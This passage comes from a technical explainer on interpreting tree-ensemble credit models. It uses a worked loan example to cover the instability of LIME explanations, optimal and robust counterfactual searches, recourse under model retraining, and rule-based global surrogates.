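A larger sample makes the income effect more consistent from run to run, but no closer to 0. With 5,000 artificial cases, its standard deviation is about 0.014. With half a million, the standard deviation falls to about 0.0014, and nearly every run gives 0.85.

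The same problem appears in reverse for Applicant B, whose high income earns no points because B's debt is also high. Lowering B's income would not change the score, but at the default width LIME still credits it with +0.85. Garreau and von Luxburg derive this effect for trees in general. A leaf with a high value adds to a feature's coefficient whenever the case lies in the same bin as the leaf on that feature, even if the two are far apart on the others. When they trained a tree on a function that was flat except for one bump, LIME gave large coefficients to cases that lined up with the bump but were far from it. They consider this undesirable, but note that such alignments are rarer when there are many features.

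### Noise from sampling and feature selection

In the loan example, the noise is small because there are only three features and LIME keeps them all. Noise matters more when LIME has to choose a handful of features from dozens. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, trained a random forest of 500 trees to classify breast tumours from 30 measurements. They ran LIME 100 times on one test case, with 1,000 artificial cases per run and a limit of five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and even the top three changed order between runs.

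LIME usually chooses features with the LASSO, a form of regression that adds them gradually. It starts with the feature most correlated with the model's outputs, then repeatedly adds the one most correlated with whatever remains unexplained. If two candidates are almost equally good, chance differences in the sample determine which is added first. To isolate this effect, Zhou and colleagues generated noise-free data from a formula with three independent features, whose coefficients were 1, 0.75 and 0.7. With 1,000 samples, the LASSO still picked the third feature before the second in about 20% of runs.

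They also measured how well repeated runs agreed, using the Jaccard index. This is the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either, so two lists of five with four features in common score 4/6, or 0.67. Over 20 runs on the breast-cancer case, the average was 0.61 for the top feature alone, 1.0 for the top two and 0.59 for the top five. LIME always found the same top two features but often swapped their order, so a reader who wanted only the most important one would have got different answers on different runs.

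The amount of noise depends heavily on the data and the model. Over 50 breast-cancer cases, the average index for the top five was 0.80, so the case above was worse than most. When Zhou and colleagues explained a neural network that predicted sepsis from 600 inputs (25 measurements at each of 24 hours), the average was 0.34.

### Why the bins matter

With fixed settings, LIME's explanation converges as the sample grows, and Garreau and von Luxburg derived a formula for the value it approaches. A feature that the model never uses gets a coefficient of 0, apart from noise. The explanation of a sum of trees is the sum of the individual trees' explanations, and small changes to the model's outputs have a limited effect on the coefficients.

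The formula also shows that the explanation depends on the applicant only through the bins. Two applicants in the same bin on every feature get the same explanation, apart from noise, even if the model scores them differently. Even very similar applicants can get quite different explanations if a bin boundary falls between them.

This does no harm in the loan example as long as the bin boundaries match the model's thresholds, but LIME takes the boundaries from the reference data, which may differ from the model's training data. Suppose the lender supplies a wealthier set of applicants, whose median income is 50. A, who earns 35, and B, who earns 45, now share a bin and get the same explanation. If a quarter of the artificial cases in that bin have incomes above 40, both applicants get a coefficient of −0.64 for income. B's was +0.85 before, although only the reference data has changed.

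The number of bins matters too. For a linear model, a feature's LIME coefficient is its true coefficient multiplied by

(mean value in the applicant's bin) − (average of the means in the other bins)

Suppose incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and an applicant earns 55. With four bins, the applicant's bin runs from 50 to 75 and has a mean of 62.5. The other three means average 45.8, so the multiplier is 16.7. With five bins, the applicant's bin runs from 40 to 60 and has a mean of 50. The other four means also average 50, so the multiplier is 0, and income disappears from the explanation no matter how much the model relies on it. When Garreau and von Luxburg ran the LIME software on a linear model with ten features, going from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero.

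The zero is defensible, because someone in the middle bin scores about the same as the average of everyone else. But readers usually take a feature's absence from the explanation to mean that the model didn't use it.

### Why the kernel width matters

The kernel width can change the direction of a feature's effect as well as its size, although in the loan example it changes only the size of the income effect. When Garreau and von Luxburg explained a model trained on wine data, one coefficient switched from negative to positive as they widened the kernel. A reader would have concluded that the feature counted against the prediction or in its favour depending on the kernel width, which explanations seldom mention.

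They advise against very small kernel widths, which give almost all the artificial cases almost no weight. A reliable fit then needs a much larger sample, and the penalty on large coefficients starts to shrink the coefficients towards zero. They find the default width satisfactory because it avoids these problems. But as the loan example shows, an explanation fitted with a wide kernel describes the model's average behaviour over a large region, which may not be what the applicant wants to know.

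In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) studied a version of LIME that weights cases by distance instead of by bins. They applied it to a model with ten features whose output was 10x₁ − 10x₂, so the first two features mattered equally and the other eight had no effect. At a kernel width of 1, LIME correctly ignored those eight but gave the first two features coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the second feature's coefficient also dropped to zero. The default weighting doesn't have this particular fault, since its coefficients for a linear model don't depend on the width.

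The same paper proves that the surrogate's prediction for the case itself is generally wrong by an amount that doesn't shrink as the sample grows. The proof covers linear models, which are the easiest for a linear surrogate to imitate. The error arises because the surrogate's inputs record only whether a value is in the applicant's bin, not the value itself. In the loan example, the score is constant within each bin, so no information is lost this way, but the surrogate is still wrong about A because income and debt interact. At the default width, it gives A a score of −0.36, when the true score is 0.

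### What the repairs fix, and what they cost

S-LIME, the repair that Zhou and colleagues propose, chooses the sample size automatically. Each time the LASSO is about to add a feature, S-LIME tests whether the leading candidate is far enough ahead of the runner-up to win again in a fresh sample. If not, it estimates how many artificial cases it needs and starts again:

n′ = n × (Z_required / Z_observed)²

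Z is the best candidate's lead, measured in standard errors. If the test requires a lead of 1.64 and the actual lead is 1.0, S-LIME needs about 2.7 times as many cases.

On the breast-cancer case, S-LIME gave the same top four features in the same order in all 20 runs, and the index for the top five rose from 0.59 to 0.85. On 50 sepsis cases, it rose from 0.34 to 0.99. S-LIME requires more computation, as Zhou and colleagues let the sample grow from 1,000 to as many as 10,000 for the forest and 100,000 for the sepsis network. They need a cap because two features with exactly equal effects would keep the test running forever. Fifth place on the breast-cancer case remained unsettled because two measurements had almost the same local effect. Reporting a tie in that situation would be more informative than sampling until one ranks higher.

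S-LIME deals only with sampling noise. For applicant A, it would make 0.85 more repeatable without making it any less dependent on the kernel.

OptiLIME, a method by Visani and colleagues, selects the kernel width. According to Zhou and colleagues, it looks for a width that balances the stability of the explanation against how closely the surrogate follows the model, but it does not improve stability at a given width. OptiLIME spares the user an arbitrary choice, but the width also determines which effect LIME estimates. In A's case, the effect of income is 0.85 at one width and 0.18 at another, and neither stability nor overall fit can determine which of these A needs.

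Another variant, DLIME, removes the randomness altogether by using existing training cases, grouped by similarity, instead of artificial ones. This requires access to the training data, which an outside auditor may not have. Zhou and colleagues also point out that it can work poorly when few real cases are close to the one being explained.

The simplest precaution is to run LIME several times and report a stability index such as the Jaccard index. Twenty runs take twenty times the computation, and a high index shows only that the runs agree. With half a million artificial cases, A's explanation would be almost perfectly stable and would still suggest that a raise helps.

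### Telling a real change from noise

Repeated runs also provide a baseline for judging other changes. Suppose a lender starts recording age in bands instead of years, and the explanations change. To judge whether the bands caused this, the lender needs to know how much the explanations would have changed anyway. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) uses the difference between two runs on unchanged data as the baseline and calls it the seed-noise floor.

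Patel trained a random forest of 200 trees to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Without retraining the forest, he replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band. He used 3, 5 or 10 bands, either of equal width or with equal numbers of people, which gave six versions of the data to compare with the original. He explained the same 120 predictions each time with LIME and with KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values for any model by sampling subsets of features. He turned off LIME's own binning, which would have grouped the ages even in the original data.

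For KernelSHAP, the typical change in the value for age was 2.4 to 59 times the noise floor across all six versions. For LIME, the change exceeded the noise floor in only two versions, both with three bands. With five or more bands, grouping the ages changed LIME's coefficient no more than running LIME again did. The change is still real, because Patel used the same random draws before and after grouping, but someone comparing two ordinary runs couldn't tell it from noise.

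LIME therefore looks less sensitive to the bands, but it was also the less consistent method, with 2.5 to 4.6 times as much variation between runs. Patel offers three possible reasons for LIME's smaller response, which the experiment can't separate:

- Because SHAP values have to add up, any change in the prediction must appear in one of them. LIME's constant term can absorb it.
- LIME fits a straight line through a model that now changes in steps with age, which may smooth the steps away.
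- LIME's noise may hide an effect of similar size.

It is also unclear whether SHAP's larger response is a fault. Patel proves that giving the forest banded ages affects KernelSHAP exactly as if it were explaining the original forest with rounded ages for both the person and the background data. So KernelSHAP was responding to a real change in the input. At most 5.8% of decisions were reversed, yet for 45% to 94% of people, KernelSHAP's value for age moved by more than noise would explain while the decision stayed the same.

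The order of the features was much steadier than their sizes. The top three were typically the same in every version, and for LIME, a second run changed the ranking more than grouping the ages did. The study covers one dataset, one feature and one forest, so the exact factors won't carry over to other models. But comparing against a second run takes little extra work, and without that comparison Patel would have reported an effect on LIME in all six versions.

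### A good average fit can miss the case itself

LIME reports a quality score, the weighted R², which measures how much of the variation in the model's outputs the surrogate reproduces over the artificial cases. In Patel's experiment, the median score was about 0.54 in all seven conditions, including the one where LIME's coefficient for age had clearly changed. The median rose to 0.62 when Patel turned LIME's binning back on, but the explanation then described ranges of values instead of the values themselves.

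The score is an average over the whole neighbourhood, so LIME's surrogate can differ from the model on the case it is meant to explain. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) tested how much this matters by comparing LIME with explanations that must match the model's output exactly at that case, a condition they call anchoring. They used 10 cases from each of 16 datasets and limited every explanation to five non-zero coefficients.

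LIME's estimate differed from the model's output in all 160 cases. The outputs ranged from −1 to +1, and the average error ranged from 0.03 on the easiest dataset to 0.78 on the hardest. In 7 of the 80 classification cases, the error was more than 1, which is half the distance between the two decisions.

Even so, LIME often had the better average fit. On a dataset of criminal defendants, for example, its error was 0.094, against 0.104 for the best anchored explanation. Koriche and colleagues show that LIME has this advantage because it doesn't have to match the model's prediction for the case being explained. The advantage grew with LIME's error on that case (correlation 0.92) and disappeared when LIME came close to matching the prediction.

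Applicant A shows the same trade-off. At the default width, LIME's surrogate has a weighted average squared error of 0.24 and gives A a score of −0.36. Anchoring it to A's correct score of 0 raises the error to 0.28. Anchoring also lowers the effect of high income from 0.85 to 0.66, which is closer to the truth for A, but it raises the effect of time in the job from 2.0 to 2.2, although the true effect is exactly 2 for every applicant. The anchored explanation still depends on the kernel.

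Koriche and colleagues argue for anchoring using another measure, relevance error, which is how much the model's output for a case differs from its outputs for other cases with the same total in the explanation. If an explanation gives two applicants the same total, a reader will expect similar outputs from the model. LIME did worse than the best anchored explanations on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. Its error was typically 1.3 times as large, and six times as large on a dataset of credit applications (0.043 against 0.007). On the datasets where the researchers varied the sample size, LIME's error was still larger even with 100,000 artificial cases.

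Finding the best anchored explanation is a hard search problem, and the exact solver usually hit its two-minute limit on datasets with more than about 150 yes/no inputs. An approximate method gave nearly identical results in under 0.15 seconds. All the models in these tests were neural networks, so how far off LIME is on tree ensembles is still unknown, but A's case shows that a single interaction between two features is enough to cause an error.

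## What is the smallest change that would reverse a decision?

Applicant A would be approved if their debt fell from 35% to 30% of income. Raising income alone would not change the decision, even though SHAP and LIME both give income a negative value.

For a tree ensemble, a solver can usually find the smallest counterfactual change within seconds and prove that no smaller one exists. It is harder to decide how to measure the size of a change, and to be sure that the change will still reverse the decision by the time A has made it.

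### Stating the problem

Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, look for a changed case x′ that solves

minimise cost(x, x′)
subject to: the model gives x′ the desired decision, and x′ is plausible and actionable

Here x is the applicant's current file. The cost is usually a weighted sum of the changes to each feature. A plausible x′ resembles real cases, and an actionable x′ is one the applicant can reach.

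An older formulation, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, combines the decision and the cost in one sum. Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *On the computation of counterfactual explanations*, write it as

loss(f(x′), y′) + C · distance(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and C sets how much distance matters. For a neural network, gradient descent can reduce this sum by following the slope of the model's output. A tree ensemble has no useful slope. As A's debt falls from 35% to 34%, 33% and 32%, the score stays at 0, and it jumps to 2 only at 30%. Some methods replace each split with a smooth curve to create a slope, but the result may then reverse the smoothed model's decision without reversing the real one's.

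### Why a forest is harder than a tree

With a single tree, we can find the nearest point in each approving leaf and take the closest. In an ensemble, an input falls into one leaf of every tree, so we have to search combinations of leaves. The loan model has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, four of which are impossible because they require debt to be both high and low. The other eight are the cells of the table. A forest of 100 trees with 32 leaves each has up to 32¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵⁰. Most are impossible, but *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2023) counted the possible ones in small random forests and found that the number passed a million after a handful of trees.

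They also cite two proofs that the problem is NP-hard. One starts from the known hard problem of satisfying as many conditions as possible from a list, where each condition has a form such as "a and not b". Each condition becomes a small tree that gives one point when the condition holds. A case that scores at least k points therefore satisfies at least k conditions, so a fast method for finding such cases in every forest would also solve the original problem quickly.

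The thresholds make the search manageable in practice. A feature with k thresholds has only k + 1 intervals, and changing its value within an interval doesn't affect the model's output. Within each interval, the value closest to the applicant's current one requires the smallest change. The solver therefore only has to choose one interval per feature, which determines the exact values.

### An exact search, step by step

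*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) builds its method, CPCF, on these intervals. For applicant A, CPCF works as follows.

1. Intervals: One variable per feature records the interval of the new value. Each interval has a cost, which is 0 for A's present intervals. If we count a thousand of income, a percentage point of debt and a year in the job as one unit each, low debt costs 5 and high income costs just over 5.
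2. Leaves: Each leaf has a variable z that is 1 if the changed case lands there and 0 otherwise. Exactly one leaf per tree can have z = 1, and choosing it forces the intervals on its path. The 2-point leaf of tree 1 requires high income and low debt.
3. Score: The sum of (leaf value × z) over all the leaves must be at least 1.
4. Cost: Among the combinations that satisfy these conditions, the solver minimises the total cost of the intervals.

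CPCF uses constraint programming, which repeatedly removes values that cannot be part of any solution. If A's debt stays above 30%, tree 1 gives 0, tree 2 gives −1 and tree 3 gives at most +1, so the total cannot exceed 0. The solver can therefore rule out debt above 30% before it tries any incomes. Every remaining solution costs at least 5. Lowering only the debt costs exactly 5 and scores 2, so it must be optimal.

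The same reasoning shows when no solution exists. If A cannot reduce the debt, no change in income or time in the job will lead to approval. An exact solver can prove this, but a heuristic may find nothing even when a solution exists.

### Three ways to solve it exactly

Parmentier and Vidal's method, OCEAN, formulates the problem as an integer program, in which every condition is a linear equation or inequality. It treats a case's path through a tree as one unit of flow that enters at the root and leaves through a single leaf. One yes/no variable per level determines whether the path turns left or right, so a tree with 31 questions on five levels needs only five such variables. The solver first lets these variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives a lower bound on the size of the change. It can discard any part of the search where this bound exceeds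 the smallest change found so far.

MaxSAT, which Raevskaya and Lehtonen applied to random forests in 2025, expresses the problem as true-or-false statements. Hard statements, such as "each tree has exactly one active leaf", must hold. Soft statements describe the applicant's current situation and carry a penalty if the solution breaks them. For applicant A, breaking "debt is above 30%" carries a penalty of 5. The method suits forests with hard voting, in which each tree casts one vote. With soft voting, trees contribute numerical scores, and translating their sums into true-or-false statements makes the problem much larger.

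Khouna and colleagues compared the three approaches on ten datasets, running 250 searches per dataset with a limit of 900 seconds per search. On soft-voting forests of 100 trees with depth 5, CPCF took a median of 1.4 to 11.6 seconds to find an optimum and prove it, depending on the dataset, while OCEAN took 5.8 to 61.9 seconds. MaxSAT was fastest on hard-voting forests but uncompetitive on soft-voting ones. CPCF also did best on XGBoost models.

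These times include setting up the problem, which accounts for much of CPCF's lead. After set-up, CPCF and OCEAN took similar times on soft-voting models. A lender that sets up the problem once and reuses it for many applicants would gain less by switching to CPCF.

Such a lender could also do more of the computation in advance. In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) first convert the whole forest into an equivalent set of non-overlapping boxes, each with a single decision. The loan model needs only two approving boxes: low debt with high income, and low debt with low income and more than two years in the job. The lender can then find a counterfactual by looking for the nearest approving box, which a search index makes very fast.

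On a disease-prediction dataset, preparing the boxes took 467 seconds and answering 1,000 queries took 32 seconds. OCEAN needed almost 12 hours for the same queries. Preparation is the bottleneck for larger forests and took nearly two hours for one with 1,000 trees of depth 10. A variant that stops after a million boxes reduced this to three minutes. Its answer is still provably optimal if the nearest approving box is no farther away than the nearest unexplored region, which was true for every query in the tests.

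### What faster searches miss

Heuristics give up the guarantee, usually to save time. Feature tweaking, by Tolomei and colleagues, takes each tree in turn, changes the case just enough to reach a favourable leaf in that tree, and checks whether the ensemble's decision has changed.

Two combinations of changes would win approval for an applicant like A who has been in the job for only one year: lower debt with a higher income, or lower debt with another year in the job. The heuristic finds the first because it takes the applicant to the 2-point leaf of tree 1. It misses the second, which requires changes in trees 2 and 3 together and can't be found from either tree alone. An applicant relying on the heuristic would therefore be advised to get a raise, even though another year in the job would work instead of a raise.

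The table gives the ranges *Counterfactual Maps* reports across five datasets for forests of 100 trees of depth 5. The distances for feature tweaking and DiCE, a general method based on random sampling, cover only successful searches.

| Method | Searches that found no answer | Average distance (optimum = 1) | Seconds per 1,000 queries, after preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual maps (exact) | 0% | 1.0 | 1.4 to 45 |
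| OCEAN (exact) | 0% | 1.0 | 619 to 42,983 |
| EECE (improved feature tweaking) | 0% | 1.0 to 2.3 | 18 to 68 |
| LIRE | 0% | 1.1 to 3.4 | 0.5 to 24 |
| DiCE | 1% to 17% | 1.0 to 4.8 | 866 to 1,951 |
| Feature tweaking | 41% to 93% | 1.0 to 3.2 | 56 to 732 |

The errors can be larger on other data. In Parmentier and Vidal's tests, feature tweaking proposed changes that were 4.8 times as large as necessary on German credit data, 10.2 times on credit card defaults and 31.7 times on online news. An applicant cannot notice such an error, because an excessive change still reverses the decision. The errors also vary from case to case, so two people who need equally small changes may receive very different advice.

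LIRE, by Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, is the most defensible fast method. It searches only regions that contain at least one real case, so it never searches more regions than there are cases. It took about a second even with 1,000 fully grown trees. Its answers can be far from optimal, though. On a spam dataset, they were about 11 times as far from the original case as the nearest counterfactual. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada argue that a change is more realistic if it leads to a region with real cases. In the loan example, every approved cell contains a past applicant, so LIRE would find the optimum.

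### Which change is nearest?

Applicant C has low debt, a low income and one year in the job. Raising C's income from 35 to just above 40 would win approval, and so would staying in the job for just over one more year. Which change is smaller depends on how we measure distance.

| Measure | Higher income | Longer in the job | Nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw units (thousands, years) | 5 | 1 | job |
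| Percentage of C's present value | 14% | 100% | income |
| Number of features changed | 1 | 1 | tie |

A common choice, which Artelt and Hammer trace to Wachter and colleagues, is to divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, the typical distance of the cases from their median. Suppose this is 10 thousand for income and 4 years for time in the job. The income route then has a distance of 0.5 and the job route 0.25, so the job route is nearer. If other applicants' job times varied less, with a deviation of 1 year, the job route's distance would be 1.0 and the income route would be nearer. The best advice for C would therefore change even if C and the model stayed the same. The deviation measures how much people differ from one another, which is only loosely related to how hard it is for one person to change.

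An optimal counterfactual is therefore optimal only for a given cost function, and several counterfactuals may tie for the lowest cost. *Counterfactual Maps* notes that ties are a particular problem when the cost is the sum of absolute changes, which is one of the most common choices. A solver that returns only one counterfactual breaks the tie arbitrarily.

Offering several answers avoids much of this problem. Parmentier and Vidal suggest solving for the smallest change, excluding that answer and solving again. C would then receive both routes and could choose between them, since C knows whether a promotion is likely and the lender does not.

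### Plausible and possible changes

Random forests make fairly arbitrary decisions in regions with little training data, and a search for the nearest approval tends to find these regions. Parmentier and Vidal exclude them with an isolation forest, a set of trees that splits the data at random until each case is alone. Unusual cases are isolated after few splits, so a short average path through the trees marks an outlier. Because the isolation forest is also made of trees, the solver can handle it like the model and require a minimum average path length.

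Khouna and colleagues set this minimum so that 10% of the training cases counted as outliers. Between 18% and 96% of CPCF's optimal counterfactuals were plausible without the constraint, depending on the dataset. Adding it made all of them plausible but raised the median time to between 9 and 43 seconds.

Plausible changes can also be much larger. In Parmentier and Vidal's test on the German credit data, the average size of the change rose from 0.09 to 1.13, about 12 times as much, when the change had to be plausible. They argue that this is not a trade-off, because a smaller change is worthless if it misleads the person who tries to make it.

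This argument is convincing when the nearby target is an artefact of the forest, but weaker when the target is merely uncommon. If A cuts debt to 30%, A joins a cell that contains only one of the 20 past applicants. A rule that required at least two would exclude that cell, and A would also have to raise income above 40. Yet the model's treatment of the cell is not an artefact, and an applicant can have a debt of 30% and a low income.

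Actionability is easier to specify if someone knows which changes are possible. Parmentier and Vidal's formulation can fix a feature such as sex, allow age only to rise, and require that anyone with a higher degree also has the lower one. Time in a job needs a constraint too, because C can wait another year, but no one can go from four years in a job to two with everything else unchanged.

### Features that move together

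Every counterfactual so far has changed some columns and held the rest fixed. In the loan data, changing income alone is unrealistic, because the debt column is a percentage of income. A earns 35 thousand and owes 35% of that, or 12.25 thousand. If A's income rose to 41 thousand and the debt stayed the same, the ratio would fall to just under 30%. A would then pass both thresholds and score 4.

A raise could therefore help A. The comparison with B correctly describes the model, but B owes 15.75 thousand, so it doesn't show what would happen to A after a raise. A can either repay 1.75 thousand or earn about 5.9 thousand more a year without borrowing more, but the search over columns finds only the repayment option.

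Causal recourse deals with this by searching over actions instead of columns. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the action that takes the least effort among those that make a favourable prediction sufficiently likely, after accounting for the action's effects on other features. This requires a causal model of how the features affect one another. For income and a debt ratio, most of this model is arithmetic. For education, employment and health, someone has to estimate or assume the effects. Khouna and colleagues leave such causal models to future versions of CPCF.

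### When the model changes first

By the time A has repaid the debt, the lender may have retrained the model. If the new debt threshold is 28%, A's 30% is no longer low enough and the score is still 0. Optimal counterfactuals are especially vulnerable to retraining because minimising the change puts them right at the edge of the approved region. Even with the same model, A would fail at 30.5%. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes one remedy for such near misses, which is to return a whole region of counterfactuals that tolerates small deviations.

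Retraining a model can invalidate a counterfactual even if the data stay the same. In *Don't Explain Noise*, Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2022) retrained random forests on identical data, changing only the random choices made in training. On most datasets, fewer than half of the nearest counterfactuals still reversed the decision, and on the worst dataset only about 20% did.

A counterfactual at the edge of the approved region has only a narrow majority of the trees' votes, so a retrained forest may reject it. If each newly trained tree approves a given case with probability p, the number of approving votes among N trees follows a binomial distribution. When p is one half, a new forest approves the case about half the time, however many trees it has. The search for a counterfactual may add to the problem by selecting points where the first forest's vote happened to be favourable.

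To help counterfactuals survive retraining, Forel and colleagues require a larger majority of the trees' votes. In a forest of 101 trees, the binomial formula shows that a 90% chance of survival requires about 56% of the votes, or 57 instead of 51. A more cautious version adds a margin because the observed share of votes is an estimate of p. The solver's task is otherwise unchanged, and the counterfactuals moved only slightly farther away. Requiring plausibility did not have the same benefit.

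The calculation assumes that the trees vary independently, as they do when a forest is retrained on the same data. But new data can easily move many trees in the same direction. In the loan example, suppose A reaches a debt of 30% and an income of 41, for a total of 4. If the debt threshold moves to 28% in either tree 1 or tree 2, A still scores 2. If it moves in both, A scores 0, and the extra margin has not helped.

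### Robust to which change?

*RobustX* (2025) cites a survey that identified about 40 robust methods. Until recently, their results were hard to compare because researchers tested each method against different model changes. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) tested six robust methods and two ordinary ones on four datasets, against the same eight kinds of change. These included retraining on a resampled dataset, adding data, changing the model's architecture and slightly altering its parameters. All the models were neural networks because two of the methods work only on those.

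Ordinary counterfactuals of the Wachter type remained valid after 52% to 68% of the model changes, depending on the dataset. Those from RobX, a method Dutta and colleagues originally designed for tree ensembles, remained valid after more than 99%. RobX adds small random variations to a candidate and checks that the model's output is consistently favourable. If it isn't, RobX moves the candidate towards a real case that passes the test. On a dataset of home-equity credit applications, the resulting counterfactuals required changes 2.2 times as large as the ordinary ones did, and 3.1 times as large with a stricter setting.

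Counterfactuals with a formal robustness guarantee can still fail when the model is retrained. One method guarantees that its counterfactuals stay valid under small changes to the network's parameters. On the breast-cancer data, 94% stayed valid under such changes, but only 11% did after retraining from a new random starting point. This does not contradict the guarantee, which covers only small parameter changes. Those changes altered 0.95% of the models' predictions on average, while retraining on resampled data altered 4.9%. A lender needs to know how it will update its model before relying on such a guarantee.

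According to *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), RobX's reliability depends on how well the classifier's probabilities are calibrated, meaning how closely they match real frequencies.

### Who should pay for robustness?

A larger change takes more effort from the applicant, and the extra effort may fall unevenly across groups. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) tested three robust methods in 7,020 runs on 39 datasets, using logistic regression and small neural networks. On most datasets, the settings whose advice most often stayed valid also directed people towards regions where favourable outcomes dominate, which usually reflect how the majority qualifies. These settings also tended to widen the gap between groups in the burden of recourse, which combines how often a group is refused with how much its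 members must change. Sometimes a stricter setting kept widening this gap after the share of advice that stayed valid had reached its maximum.

In the loan data, eight of the nine approved applicants have high incomes. A counterfactual kept close to these applicants would have A earn more as well as owe less, although owing less would be enough for the model to approve A.

Ganesh and colleagues propose that the lender take on part of the burden. Training usually produces several models of nearly equal accuracy, and the lender could deploy one that honours its earlier advice. If a random acceptable model approves a given person with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent models does is

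1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.5, having three models to choose from raises the chance from 50% to 87.5%. But the lender can deploy only one model for everyone, and the model that works for one applicant may not work for another. In the experiments, choosing the best of 10 or 100 models for the whole group still increased survival, mostly where survival had been moderate, but some of the advice sometimes still failed. The benefit also doesn't extend to other lenders, who have no reason to choose the same model.

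### When many people follow the advice

Recourse advice can also stop working because people follow it. Suppose applicants learn that a debt ratio of 30% wins approval, and many reach it by moving loans into relatives' names. Their recorded debt falls, but their ability to repay does not improve. When the lender retrains its model on their repayment records, low recorded debt will predict repayment less well, and the new model may reject people who followed the advice.

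König and colleagues studied this effect in simulations and in a model of college admissions based on real data. They compared ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse with improvement-focused recourse, which looks for the easiest action that makes a person likely to be qualified, not just likely to be accepted. They then refitted the model on data in which a third of the people had followed the advice. In the admissions setting, the acceptance rate of those people fell by nearly 80% with both ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse, but did not change with improvement-focused recourse.

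The size of the drop reflects how König and colleagues designed the settings. Each had one feature that caused the outcome and one that was only a symptom of it. They made the symptom easier to change, so the first two methods recommended changing it. A lender whose model relies mainly on real causes of repayment would see a smaller drop.

Improvement-focused recourse can also fail when a model is refitted. König and colleagues construct a case in which job applicants follow advice to earn a degree, which helps make them qualified, but the refitted model still rejects them. Only the less able applicants received this advice, so the average ability of degree holders falls. The method maintained its acceptance rates in all their experiments, but using it requires knowing which features cause the outcome, and a lender can seldom determine that from repayment records.

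## How well can a short set of rules stand in for the whole model?

Two rules reproduce every decision of the loan model. Both require debt of at most 30%. One also requires income above 40, and the other requires more than 2 years in the job. The model approves applicants who meet either rule and refuses everyone else.

Few real ensembles can be reduced to a short set of rules without loss. A short global surrogate may agree with the ensemble on most cases and still be wrong about one kind of person nearly every time. An exact rule-based copy is always possible in principle, but it can be much longer than the ensemble.

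### One rule that is right 19 times out of 20

Suppose the lender shortens the two rules to "approve if debt is at most 30%". This rule matches the model's decision for 19 of the 20 past applicants, so its fidelity is 95%. The remaining applicant has low debt, a low income and a short time in the job. Applicant C has the same profile, so the rule would approve C, whom the model refuses.

Only two past applicants have both low debt and a low income, and the rule disagrees with the model on one of them, so its fidelity for that group is 50%. Overall fidelity also depends on who applies. If all eight kinds of applicant were equally common, it would fall to 87.5% with the same rule and model.

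Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, found the same thing with real credit data. They used answer-set programming, in which the user writes down requirements and a solver searches for solutions that meet them. Their requirements excluded, for example, any rule that covered less than 2% of cases, and the solver then looked for accurate rules with wide coverage.

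On data about credit-card customers in Taiwan, the solver chose one or two of the roughly 16,000 rules in a random forest. These matched the forest's predictions for 91% of customers but identified only 36% of the customers the forest predicted would default. The figures imply that the forest predicted default for roughly 12% of customers, so a rule predicting that nobody would default would have matched the forest about 88% of the time.

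RuleFit, an older method that gives each rule a weight, agreed with its forest on 98% of the same customers and found 98% of the expected defaults, but it needed 110 terms on average. On German credit data, the solver's two rules agreed with the forest on 85% of cases, against RuleFit's 81%. But they found only 25% of the cases that the forest put in the rarer class, while RuleFit found 83%, so comparing average agreement alone would hide how much of the rarer class the two rules missed.

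### Fitting a small tree to the model's answers

The simplest way to get a surrogate is to train a small decision tree on the ensemble's predictions for the training cases instead of the true outcomes. This works for any model because it requires only the model's outputs.

In the loan example, the Gini gain is 0.405 for a first split on debt, 0.245 for income and 0.005 for time in the job. The tree therefore splits on debt first, and everyone with high debt falls into a leaf labelled "refused". Among the ten people with low debt, the best split is on income. That leaves two people with low debt and low income, one approved and one refused, whom the tree separates with a last split on time in the job.

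A limit on the size of the tree can prevent that last split. If every leaf must contain at least 10% of the training cases (2 of the 20), the tree stops one question earlier and gives both people the same decision, so it again matches the model on 19 of 20 cases. Limits like this keep a surrogate readable but remove the rarest distinctions first.

### Taking rules from the trees themselves

A second approach starts from the split conditions already in the ensemble's trees. Deng (2014) describes it in *Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees*.

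1. Extract: list every path from the top of a tree to a leaf. Each path is a set of conditions.
2. Measure: ignore the score or class in the leaf and give each path the most common outcome among all the training cases that meet its conditions. Record how many cases it covers (its frequency), how often it is wrong (its error) and how many conditions it has (its length).
3. Prune: leave out one condition at a time and recalculate the error. If (new error − old error) / old error is below a threshold such as 0.05, delete the condition. A tiny constant replaces the old error when that is 0.
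4. Select: remove rules that largely repeat one another. Deng treats each rule as a yes/no feature, trains another forest on these features with a penalty on long rules, and keeps the rules that this forest uses.
5. Order: choose the rule with the lowest error, preferring frequent rules and then short ones if there is a tie. Set aside the cases it covers, recalculate everything on the rest, and repeat until no rule does better than giving all the remaining cases their most common outcome.

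The loan example has no repayment records, so we can use the model's decisions as the outcomes. The three trees have seven paths.

| Path | Most common decision | Error | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above 40, debt at most 30% | approve | 0% | 40% |
| Income above 40, debt over 30% | refuse | 0% | 10% |
| Income 40 or less | refuse | 10% | 50% |
| Debt at most 30% | approve | 10% | 50% |
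| Debt over 30% | refuse | 0% | 50% |
| Over 2 years in job | tie | 50% | 50% |
| 2 years or less in job | refuse | 40% | 50% |

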